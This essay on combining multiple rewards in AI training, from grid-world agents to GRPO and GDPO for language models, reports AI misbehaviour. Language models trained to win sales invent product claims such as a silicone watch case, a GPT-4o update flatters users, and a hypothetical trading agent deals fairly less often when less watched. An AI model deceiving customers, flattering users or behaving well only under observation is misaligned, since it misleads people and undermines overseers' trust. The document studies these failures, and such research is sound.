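SFELLA and the thresholded rule did equally well on both bottle puzzles and on Doors by the end of training, but SFELLA made fewer mistakes before then. The thresholded agent sometimes stalled in the breakable version of the bottle puzzle. When it held two bottles and was still exploring randomly a lot, every way of finishing carried too much risk of breaking one, so it stopped finishing. The SFELLA agent kept moving because SFELLA always gives the task some weight.

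In Sokoban the thresholded rule did far better than SFELLA during training, and it still did better afterwards, scoring 40 against 4.36. The cause seems to be the scale of the rewards. When the researchers made the side-effect penalty ten times larger, SFELLA's training score rose to 10.92, slightly above the thresholded rule's 10.72. When they made it ten times smaller, both methods did badly. The designer still has to find suitable numbers with either rule.

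The researchers later compared SFELLA with MORE in a world where an agent had to keep up its supplies of food and drink and could also collect gold. With only food and drink, the two behaved almost identically. When a gold tile was worth 16 times its original value, SFELLA spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps on it and MORE spent 40. SFELLA's average food and drink rewards fell only slightly. MORE visited the gold less often once the gold's value passed a certain point, because more gold hardly raised a score already close to its ceiling.

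These worlds were tiny, with two or three objectives, and the work is several years old. It supports using a curve instead of a threshold when an agent has to behave acceptably while it is still learning. It doesn't show which curve suits trust, because nobody in these worlds could lose trust in the agent or leave.

### Goals with a limit, and sharing

Pihlakas (2024) argues in *From homeostasis to resource sharing* that many goals are bounded. An animal needs food, but too much food harms it, and extra food can't make up for a lack of water. Money is different because more is always useful, though each extra unit adds less. He treats safety goals as soft constraints whose weight should grow exponentially as the agent moves further from the target, so that a large enough profit can't simply outweigh them.

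A bounded goal would stop the trading agent from building up trust through endless concessions, but the penalty should apply only when trust is below the target. Suppose the company sets a target of 7 and subtracts the squared distance from it. If trust is at 8, a fair deal raises it to 9 and scores 1 − 4 = −3, while no deal scores −1, so the agent would refuse the fair deal. If only shortfalls count, the agent has no reason to refuse fair deals, though once trust is well above 7 it can use a squeeze without penalty.

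The tests take place on a small grid with separate scores for food, drink, injuries, coins and cooperation. In the sharing test, two agents have one food tile, which never runs out but can be used by only one agent at a time. An agent earns a cooperation score whenever the other one eats. On this test, an agent with handwritten rules averaged 41.5, and one moving at random averaged −87. After about a million training steps, three standard learning algorithms scored between −82 and −90 when the layout changed between episodes. Some scored much higher when the layout stayed fixed, but the best still reached only −3.6.

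The same algorithms also did no better than random movement when food was a bounded goal, although one of them, DQN, was nearly perfect when more food was always better. Because these algorithms learn from a single reward, the results show how hard the tasks are for ordinary methods, but not that an agent with separate quantities would succeed. The published comparison reports only one overall score per agent, so it doesn't show whether an agent failed by going hungry or by hogging the food.

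OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a language model that received its observations as text, scored 11.35 on sharing in a single run, much better than the trained algorithms. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) examined language models more closely. They removed the grid and gave GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku only the essential numbers, with ten runs of 100 steps for each test. They also showed the models their rewards after every step, and these rewards correctly penalised excess or shrank as a total grew.

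Both models could mostly keep one quantity near a target, but they often failed after a good start when they had to manage two independent quantities. In one run, GPT-4o mini was 287 units above the target for the second quantity at step 28. It then raised its consumption by 5 units at a time, with a few interruptions, until it was consuming 325 units in one step and was almost 11,000 units above the target.

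Another test resembles the trading problem more closely. The models could collect up to ten units per step, divided between two goals with diminishing returns, so an even split was best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a reasonable balance but put everything into the first goal from step 11 on, and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint to balance the goals improved results considerably, but in one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini still went from an even split to an all-or-nothing one within six steps.

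Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that training on weighted sums has made the models tend to maximise one thing without limit. They also suggest that the models may be imitating their own recent actions, and the regular increases of 5 fit that explanation at least as well. The paper presents selected failures without overall failure rates, and both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. The experiments are still a warning that giving a model the right rule doesn't guarantee it will follow it for a hundred steps. A company could ask the model only to estimate r and t for each option and have ordinary code apply the rule, which would then stay fixed even if the estimates drifted.

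### Who sets the numbers

Every rule leaves some judgement to a person. A weighted sum needs an exchange rate between money and trust. A trust-first rule needs only a ranking of the two, but that ranking is extreme. A floor requires someone to decide how much loss is tolerable and, if the floor applies to an average, whose losses may offset whose gains. SFELLA needs a scale for each dimension and a zero point, below which any value counts as a loss.

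An algorithm can do part of this work. Constrained learning finds the weight needed to enforce a set minimum, and the method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues finds the weight needed to make an agent follow a moral norm. Neither can derive the minimum or the norm itself, because both address only the technical problem of encoding values, not the ethical problem of which values to encode.

In the running example, the company sets the numbers and the suppliers bear many of the consequences. An average floor suits the company, which earns 2 per exchange instead of 1, but the supplier who loses out had no part in choosing it. Floors for each deal are easier to negotiate with outsiders than weights are, because few suppliers could say whether 0.4 is a fair weight for their trust. A supplier can understand a promise that no deal will knowingly leave it worse off, put that promise in a contract,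 and complain when the agent breaks it.

### The objection that everything ends in one choice

One objection to keeping resources and trust separate is that the agent still makes one choice, usually from one number. SFELLA computes a single score for each option, and constrained learning trains on r + λt. Ghasemi and Crowley, who favour separate objectives, also ask whether any design can avoid eventually reducing all ethical guidance to one scalar. If none can, they say, this may be a structural limitation of standard reinforcement learning.

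The sceptic is right about the choice, but the company can also store the agent's estimates of r and t for every option, along with the floor in force at the time. An auditor who finds a squeeze in the log can then tell whether the agent misjudged the effect on trust, the floor was too low, or the agent ignored the floor, and can choose the repair that fits the fault.

The company can also test a new rule on old decisions. If it is considering a floor of +2, it can apply that floor to last year's options and find that the agent would have conceded every time, losing 7 units per exchange compared with fair dealing. It can then reject the floor before losing any money. However, the test uses the offers suppliers actually made, and they would have made different ones after a year of concessions.

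Inspection can also cover how an agent behaves when conditions change. Ghasemi and Crowley propose measuring how often an agent shows a trait, such as honesty, before and after a change of partners or incentives, then dividing the second rate by the first. If the trading agent deals fairly in 90% of exchanges with its usual suppliers but in 45% with suppliers who rarely check deliveries, the ratio is 0.5. The company would learn from a low ratio that the agent's fairness depends on how closely it is watched, which neither the rule nor the trust scores of its usual suppliers would show.

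## Single and separate rewards in training language models

Most of the agents discussed so far operate in small simulated worlds, but developers of language models face the same design problem in products that millions of people use. After a model has learned to predict text, developers score its answers to questions and train it to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. They often use several scores, for correctness, safety, length or users' approval, and have to decide how to combine them.

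### Training a model to sell

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, to write competing sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. GPT-4o mini played twenty customers with different life stories, who each read both pitches for a product and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. Finally, GPT-4o compared new pitches with the product descriptions and flagged false claims.

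The headline result is that sales rose by 6.3% while deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods:

| Llama's training | Gain in win rate, in points | Pitches flagged as misrepresentation |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 2.28% |
| Preferred pitches | 6.26 | 2.41% |
| Preferred pitches and comments | 5.93 | 2.60% |

"Sales" here measures how often customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's, so a gain of 6.26 points means they preferred it about 56% of the time. The 14% rise in deception is about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and two of the three checks gave a deception rate of 2.54% for both the untrained and the trained model.

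A second experiment gives better evidence. When El and Zou described the customers by age, income and education instead of life stories, the share of flagged pitches rose from 2.44% to 3.58% after training with the second method, and the share was higher in all three checks of the trained model than in any check of the untrained one. The win rate rose by 7.09 points.

Deception did not always help sales. With the original customers, the share of Qwen's pitches that were flagged rose from 0.91% to 1.43% under the first method, but its win rate rose by only 0.08 points. Results also varied in the study's other tasks. When the models wrote social media posts, disinformation nearly tripled for Qwen under the second method, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, but fell by 29% for Llama.

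In pitches for a watch case, the untrained model made no claim about the material, while a trained model promised soft, flexible silicone, which the product description never mentioned. The models had instructions to stay truthful. Customers' comments carry much more information than a single choice, but training on them did not reduce the false claims. A customer who has only read the pitch can explain why silicone sounds attractive without knowing that the model invented it.

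El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, so the sales gain carried over to human readers. But the customers used in training were simulated, and nobody measured trust, for example by testing whether customers who received the watch case and discovered what it was made of would buy from the same seller again. The experiment shows what can happen when a reward omits honesty, but not how much the false claims would have reduced trust.

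### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem with a real product in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, within days of the release. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

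OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that its training combines several reward signals, and that the weight given to each shapes the model's behaviour. For the update that made the model more sycophantic, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting flattery.

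OpenAI gives no weights or measurements, but invented figures can show how this could happen in a weighted sum. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 on the main reward and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. With 90% of the weight on the main reward, the honest answer wins by 0.68 to 0.45. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.65 to 0.60. The flattering answer wins whenever the main reward's share is below about 57%. It still scores 0.3 lower on the main reward, but its higher user feedback score now outweighs that gap.

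The tests before release missed the problem partly because they measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users and looked at signals such as their thumbs-up ratings, which were good. Its release process had no test for flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users seemed to like it.

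Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let problems such as deception block a release even when user ratings are good. Under such a rule, no number of thumbs-up ratings can make up for failing a test. Because the rule applies outside training, it can stop the release of a flattering model without changing what the reward encourages.

### Why people like flattering advice

Users' ratings are a poor check on flattery because people tend to enjoy it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute, such as a quarrel with relatives, and read an AI's verdict on their behaviour. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the average ratings for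 the flattering version relative to the non-flattering one.

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief in being in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |

The last row combines questions about apologising, trying to make things better and changing one's own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an extended version in *Science* with another 801 participants, who again imagined a conflict. Their willingness to repair it was 21% lower after flattering advice. Telling them that a person, not an AI, had written the advice did not significantly change this effect.

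The comparison exaggerates the effect of ordinary flattery. In the live study, Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The study therefore compared approval with disapproval, and the effect of a neutral adviser might fall somewhere in between. Participants also reported only their intentions, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

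The approving chatbot was realistic, endorsing users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 models, AI affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

The rows about trust pose a problem for reward design. If a company kept separate rewards for answer quality and user trust, the participants' ratings suggest that the flattering chatbot would beat the critical one on both, so no choice of weights could reverse the order. The friend or relative who doesn't get an apology bears the loss but never rates the conversation. A separate trust reward protects only the people whose trust someone measures, and those people may trust a chatbot that doesn't deserve it.

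### Separate models for reward and cost

Developers had begun to separate their scores before the GPT-4o episode. In 2023, Dai and colleagues published *Safe RLHF*, a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that treats helpfulness and harm as different quantities. In the usual method, annotators judge which of two answers is better overall, so they have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. Dai and colleagues asked annotators separately which answer was more helpful and which was less harmful, and had them mark each answer as safe or unsafe.

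They used these judgements to train a reward model, which estimates helpfulness, and a cost model, which estimates harm. The cost is above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones. The language model then learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average cost at or below a limit. This is constrained learning with a maximum level of harm instead of a minimum level of trust.

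The method removes the need to guess a fixed weight for harm relative to help. But the model still learns from a weighted combination of the two scores at each update, and because the limit applies to average harm, many harmless answers can offset a very harmful one, just as six suppliers' gains offset the seventh's loss. A company could build a similar cost model for damage to trust, but it would have to check that low damage among most customers doesn't hide serious damage to a few.

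More recent work has changed another step in training, where several scores become one signal.

### Normalising each reward first

GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, is the remedy that Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed in January 2026 for the collapse described at the beginning. The method that causes this collapse, called GRPO, adds up each answer's rewards before comparing the totals within a group of answers to the same question. GDPO makes the comparison separately for each reward:

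1. For each reward, it subtracts the group's average from every answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. This is the answer's advantage on that reward.
2. It adds up each answer's advantages, with weights if the designer wants them.
3. It rescales the results across the whole training batch, so that the signal doesn't grow as the designer adds rewards.

GDPO's first step restores one of the distinctions that GRPO loses. When one of two answers earns no reward, GRPO gives them advantages of ±0.71 whether the other earns one reward or two. Before the final rescaling, GDPO gives them ±0.71 for one reward and ±1.41 for two.

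Suppose a language model attempts the same negotiation with the supplier three times, and the results are a squeeze, a fair deal and no deal. The average change in resources is 3 and the standard deviation is 4.36, so the squeeze has a resource advantage of (8 − 3) / 4.36 = 1.15. The average change in trust is −1.67 and the standard deviation is 3.79, so the squeeze has a trust advantage of −1.14.

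| Deal | Sum of rewards | GRPO advantage | Resource advantage | Trust advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Squeeze | 2 | 0.58 | 1.15 | −1.14 | 0.00 |
| Fair deal | 2 | 0.58 | −0.46 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| No deal | 0 | −1.15 | −0.69 | 0.44 | −0.25 |

The GDPO column uses unrounded figures and leaves out the final rescaling. GRPO encourages the squeeze and the fair deal equally, while GDPO encourages the fair deal and neither encourages nor discourages the squeeze.

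Dividing each reward by its standard deviation amounts to choosing weights. Trust varied a little less than resources in this group, so each unit of trust counted 1.15 times as much as a unit of resources. This solves the problem of units, because measuring trust on a scale twice as fine would also double its standard deviation and leave the advantages unchanged. But the weights depend on which other answers are in the group. If the model also produces two concessions, the squeeze moves ahead of the fair deal, although neither deal has changed. The squeeze then scores 0.10, the fair deal 0.07 and each concession 0.05.

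Some mixes still cannot be told apart. If the three attempts are a squeeze, a fair deal and a concession, the resource advantages are 1, 0 and −1, and the trust advantages are −1, 0 and 1. The two advantages add up to zero for every deal, as in GRPO. This happens whenever two rewards have equal weight and every attempt in the group has the same total, because any difference in one reward is then matched by an opposite difference in the other.

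Liu and colleagues give an example of three answers, two of which earn only the first reward and one only the second. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. That is true for each reward separately, but training uses the sum of the advantages, which is zero for all three answers, so GDPO does not separate them. With three or more rewards, GDPO can separate some answers with equal totals, because the rewards' standard deviations no longer have to match.

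Normalising can also hide how serious a loss is. With only two answers in a group, any difference on a reward becomes ±0.71, whatever its size. If a squeeze lost 600 units of trust instead of 6 and were compared with a fair deal, GDPO would give the squeeze +0.71 for resources and −0.71 for trust. These cancel, so the model would learn nothing from the comparison. GRPO adds the rewards before normalising, so it would compare −592 for the squeeze with 2 for the fair deal and clearly favour the fair deal. Larger groups allow more extreme normalised scores, but even with 16 answers, no answer can score below −3.75 on any one reward. A company worried about rare disasters would need a separate rule for them.

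The invented GPT-4o figures show another limit of GDPO, which is that adding a new reward still weakens the effect of the old one. With equal weights, the main reward gives the honest answer +0.71 and the flattering one −0.71, and user feedback gives the reverse. The two cancel out, so GDPO would stop training the model to flatter but wouldn't train it to be honest either.

### What GDPO achieved

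Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen models to use software tools, with one reward for making the right calls and another for following the required format. With GDPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs and followed the format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. The gains were smaller for a model twice that size. When Liu and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the model was almost as accurate as with ordinary GRPO but never learned the format.

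They then trained three models on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME, a difficult American competition:

| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
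| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GRPO and GDPO both made answers much shorter and lost some accuracy on this test, but GDPO lost less accuracy. According to the abstract, GDPO "consistently outperforms" GRPO. Across the three models and five sets of mathematics problems, GDPO did better on length in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one.

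With every method, the models improved on the easier reward first. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. In the 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. A trading company might face the same difficulty, since a model can make money in one deal but needs many deals to build trust.

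Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. With this condition, GDPO raised the larger DeepSeek model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, which is higher than before training, but the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO reached 53.3% accuracy, with 29.2% of answers over the limit.

Applied to trading, this condition would count resources only if a deal doesn't lower trust. The squeeze then scores (0, −6), so its resource gain no longer offsets the lost trust. The fair deal and the concession still tie at 2. The designer should also apply the condition only to gains, because otherwise it would erase the financial loss from a deal that lost both money and trust.

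The coding experiment separates the effect of adding a missing reward from the effect of normalising. Liu and colleagues trained the larger DeepSeek model to pass tests within a length limit, then added a third reward for code that runs without errors. The table gives the share of programs with such errors.

| Test set | GRPO without the error reward | GRPO with it | GDPO with it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
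| Apps | 25.0% | 20.3% | 18.8% |
| CodeContests | 14.1% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 7.0% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Taco | 37.7% | 30.0% | 28.0% |

On every test set, adding the reward reduced errors more than switching to GDPO did afterwards. A company that has never measured trust should probably measure it, even crudely, before worrying about normalisation.

The rewards in these experiments are based on correctness, format, length and errors, which a program can check as soon as the answer is finished. A supplier's trust, which was not among the rewards, depends on later events and on what the supplier finds out, so GDPO's results on mathematics and code don't show that it would improve negotiations.

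Other researchers have adopted the method. *APE* (2026) uses it to train models that improve prompts for image generators, with another model scoring each image on several points. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that searches for information, and combines the separate advantages in a weighted sum. In both cases the model learns from one final number per answer, as it does under GRPO.

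### Social feedback instead of a fixed score

*Rethinking AI Alignment*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that two failures of current AI systems plausibly have the same cause. The failures are *hallucination*, which means producing fluent but false content, and *moral drift*, a slide towards exploitative or harmful behaviour. The proposed cause, which the paper calls *feedback collapse*, is that developers compress complex human values into scores and fix those scores before training. When conditions change, the model keeps optimising for scores that no longer match what people want.

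The proposed remedy is *social reinforcement learning*, in which agents would learn among other agents that criticise them, observe them, track their reputations and punish misconduct. The agents and their critics would keep negotiating over values, so people would not have to specify the right ones once and for all.

Feedback collapse combines two faults that need different repairs. The score goes out of date, and it compresses resources and trust into one number. Suppose a squeeze gains 8 units of resources and suppliers become more alert, so it now loses 10 units of trust instead of 6. A frozen score still rewards the squeeze with 8 − 6 = 2, while an updated score gives it −2. The paper's case is strong here, since fresh feedback corrects a real mistake. But if the loss of trust is still 6, even an updated sum gives the squeeze and the fair deal the same total. Separate scores would show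 the difference, but they would also need updating to stay current.

The claim of a common cause is harder to accept for hallucination, because models trained only to predict text, without any human scores, also produce fluent falsehoods. Bad feedback can worsen the problem or fail to correct it, but it can't be the whole explanation.

Social feedback can also make a model's behaviour worse. The GPT-4o update added users' reactions to training, which OpenAI says probably increased the flattery. In El and Zou's study, false claims rose even though customers gave detailed comments as well as choices. Defenders of the proposal could answer that these customers were poor critics because they saw only the pitch. A critic with access to the product description could have caught the invented silicone. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrications using outside knowledge. The critics'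 access to evidence therefore matters more than whether the feedback is social.

Adding more critics helps only if they aren't biased in the same direction. Suppose each critic independently judges an answer correctly 60% of the time. A majority of five is then right 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if flattery sways the critics so that each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this objection to learning from human feedback in general, arguing that people's judgements can be systematically biased, including by a taste for flattery, so an agent has to learn which judges to believe. Peer agents may be worse than people in this respect, because language models trained on similar text could easily share blind spots.

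As described earlier, false reputation ratings reduced cooperation in Song and colleagues' COOPER simulation, and misconduct goes unpunished if nobody notices it. A reputation is also usually one number, so an agent with a high score might be honest with everyone, or it might be dishonest with the few partners who don't talk to the others.

Critics could still give better feedback than a frozen score if they held different information, reported on honesty and harm separately, and lost influence when they were wrong. The design would need evidence to check them against, such as the product description in El and Zou's test or a company's records of its own deals. "Ongoing negotiation" can't supply that evidence by itself, and it favours whoever has the most bargaining power. The squeezed supplier would have to be one of the critics, and its complaint would have to affect the feedback even if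 every other supplier were content.

### Whether anyone trains on trust

None of the language-model training runs described here used a separate reward for a partner's trust. El and Zou rewarded being chosen. OpenAI's ratings recorded approval of an answer, which a flattering answer can get as easily as a reliable one. Dai and colleagues separated helpfulness from harm, and Liu and colleagues separated qualities that a program can check. Cheng and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire but didn't train a model on the answers. A published run with a trust reward may exist, but these results can't show what such a reward would do.

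The agents that did learn from reputation, such as those in LR2, were small networks playing simple games, and their reputation went directly into a single payoff. So none of this work tests whether separate rewards would make a language model treat its partners better.

A direct test would train three copies of one model in repeated negotiations, where the partner decides each time how much to risk and sometimes discovers past lies. One copy would learn from money alone, one from the sum of money and trust, and one from money and trust as separate rewards, with a minimum level of trust. All three would need the same trust measurements, or one could do better because it had more information rather than because its rewards were separate. The testers would also have to check whether the models' statements were true, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' study gave higher trust ratings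 to the chatbot instructed to agree with them.
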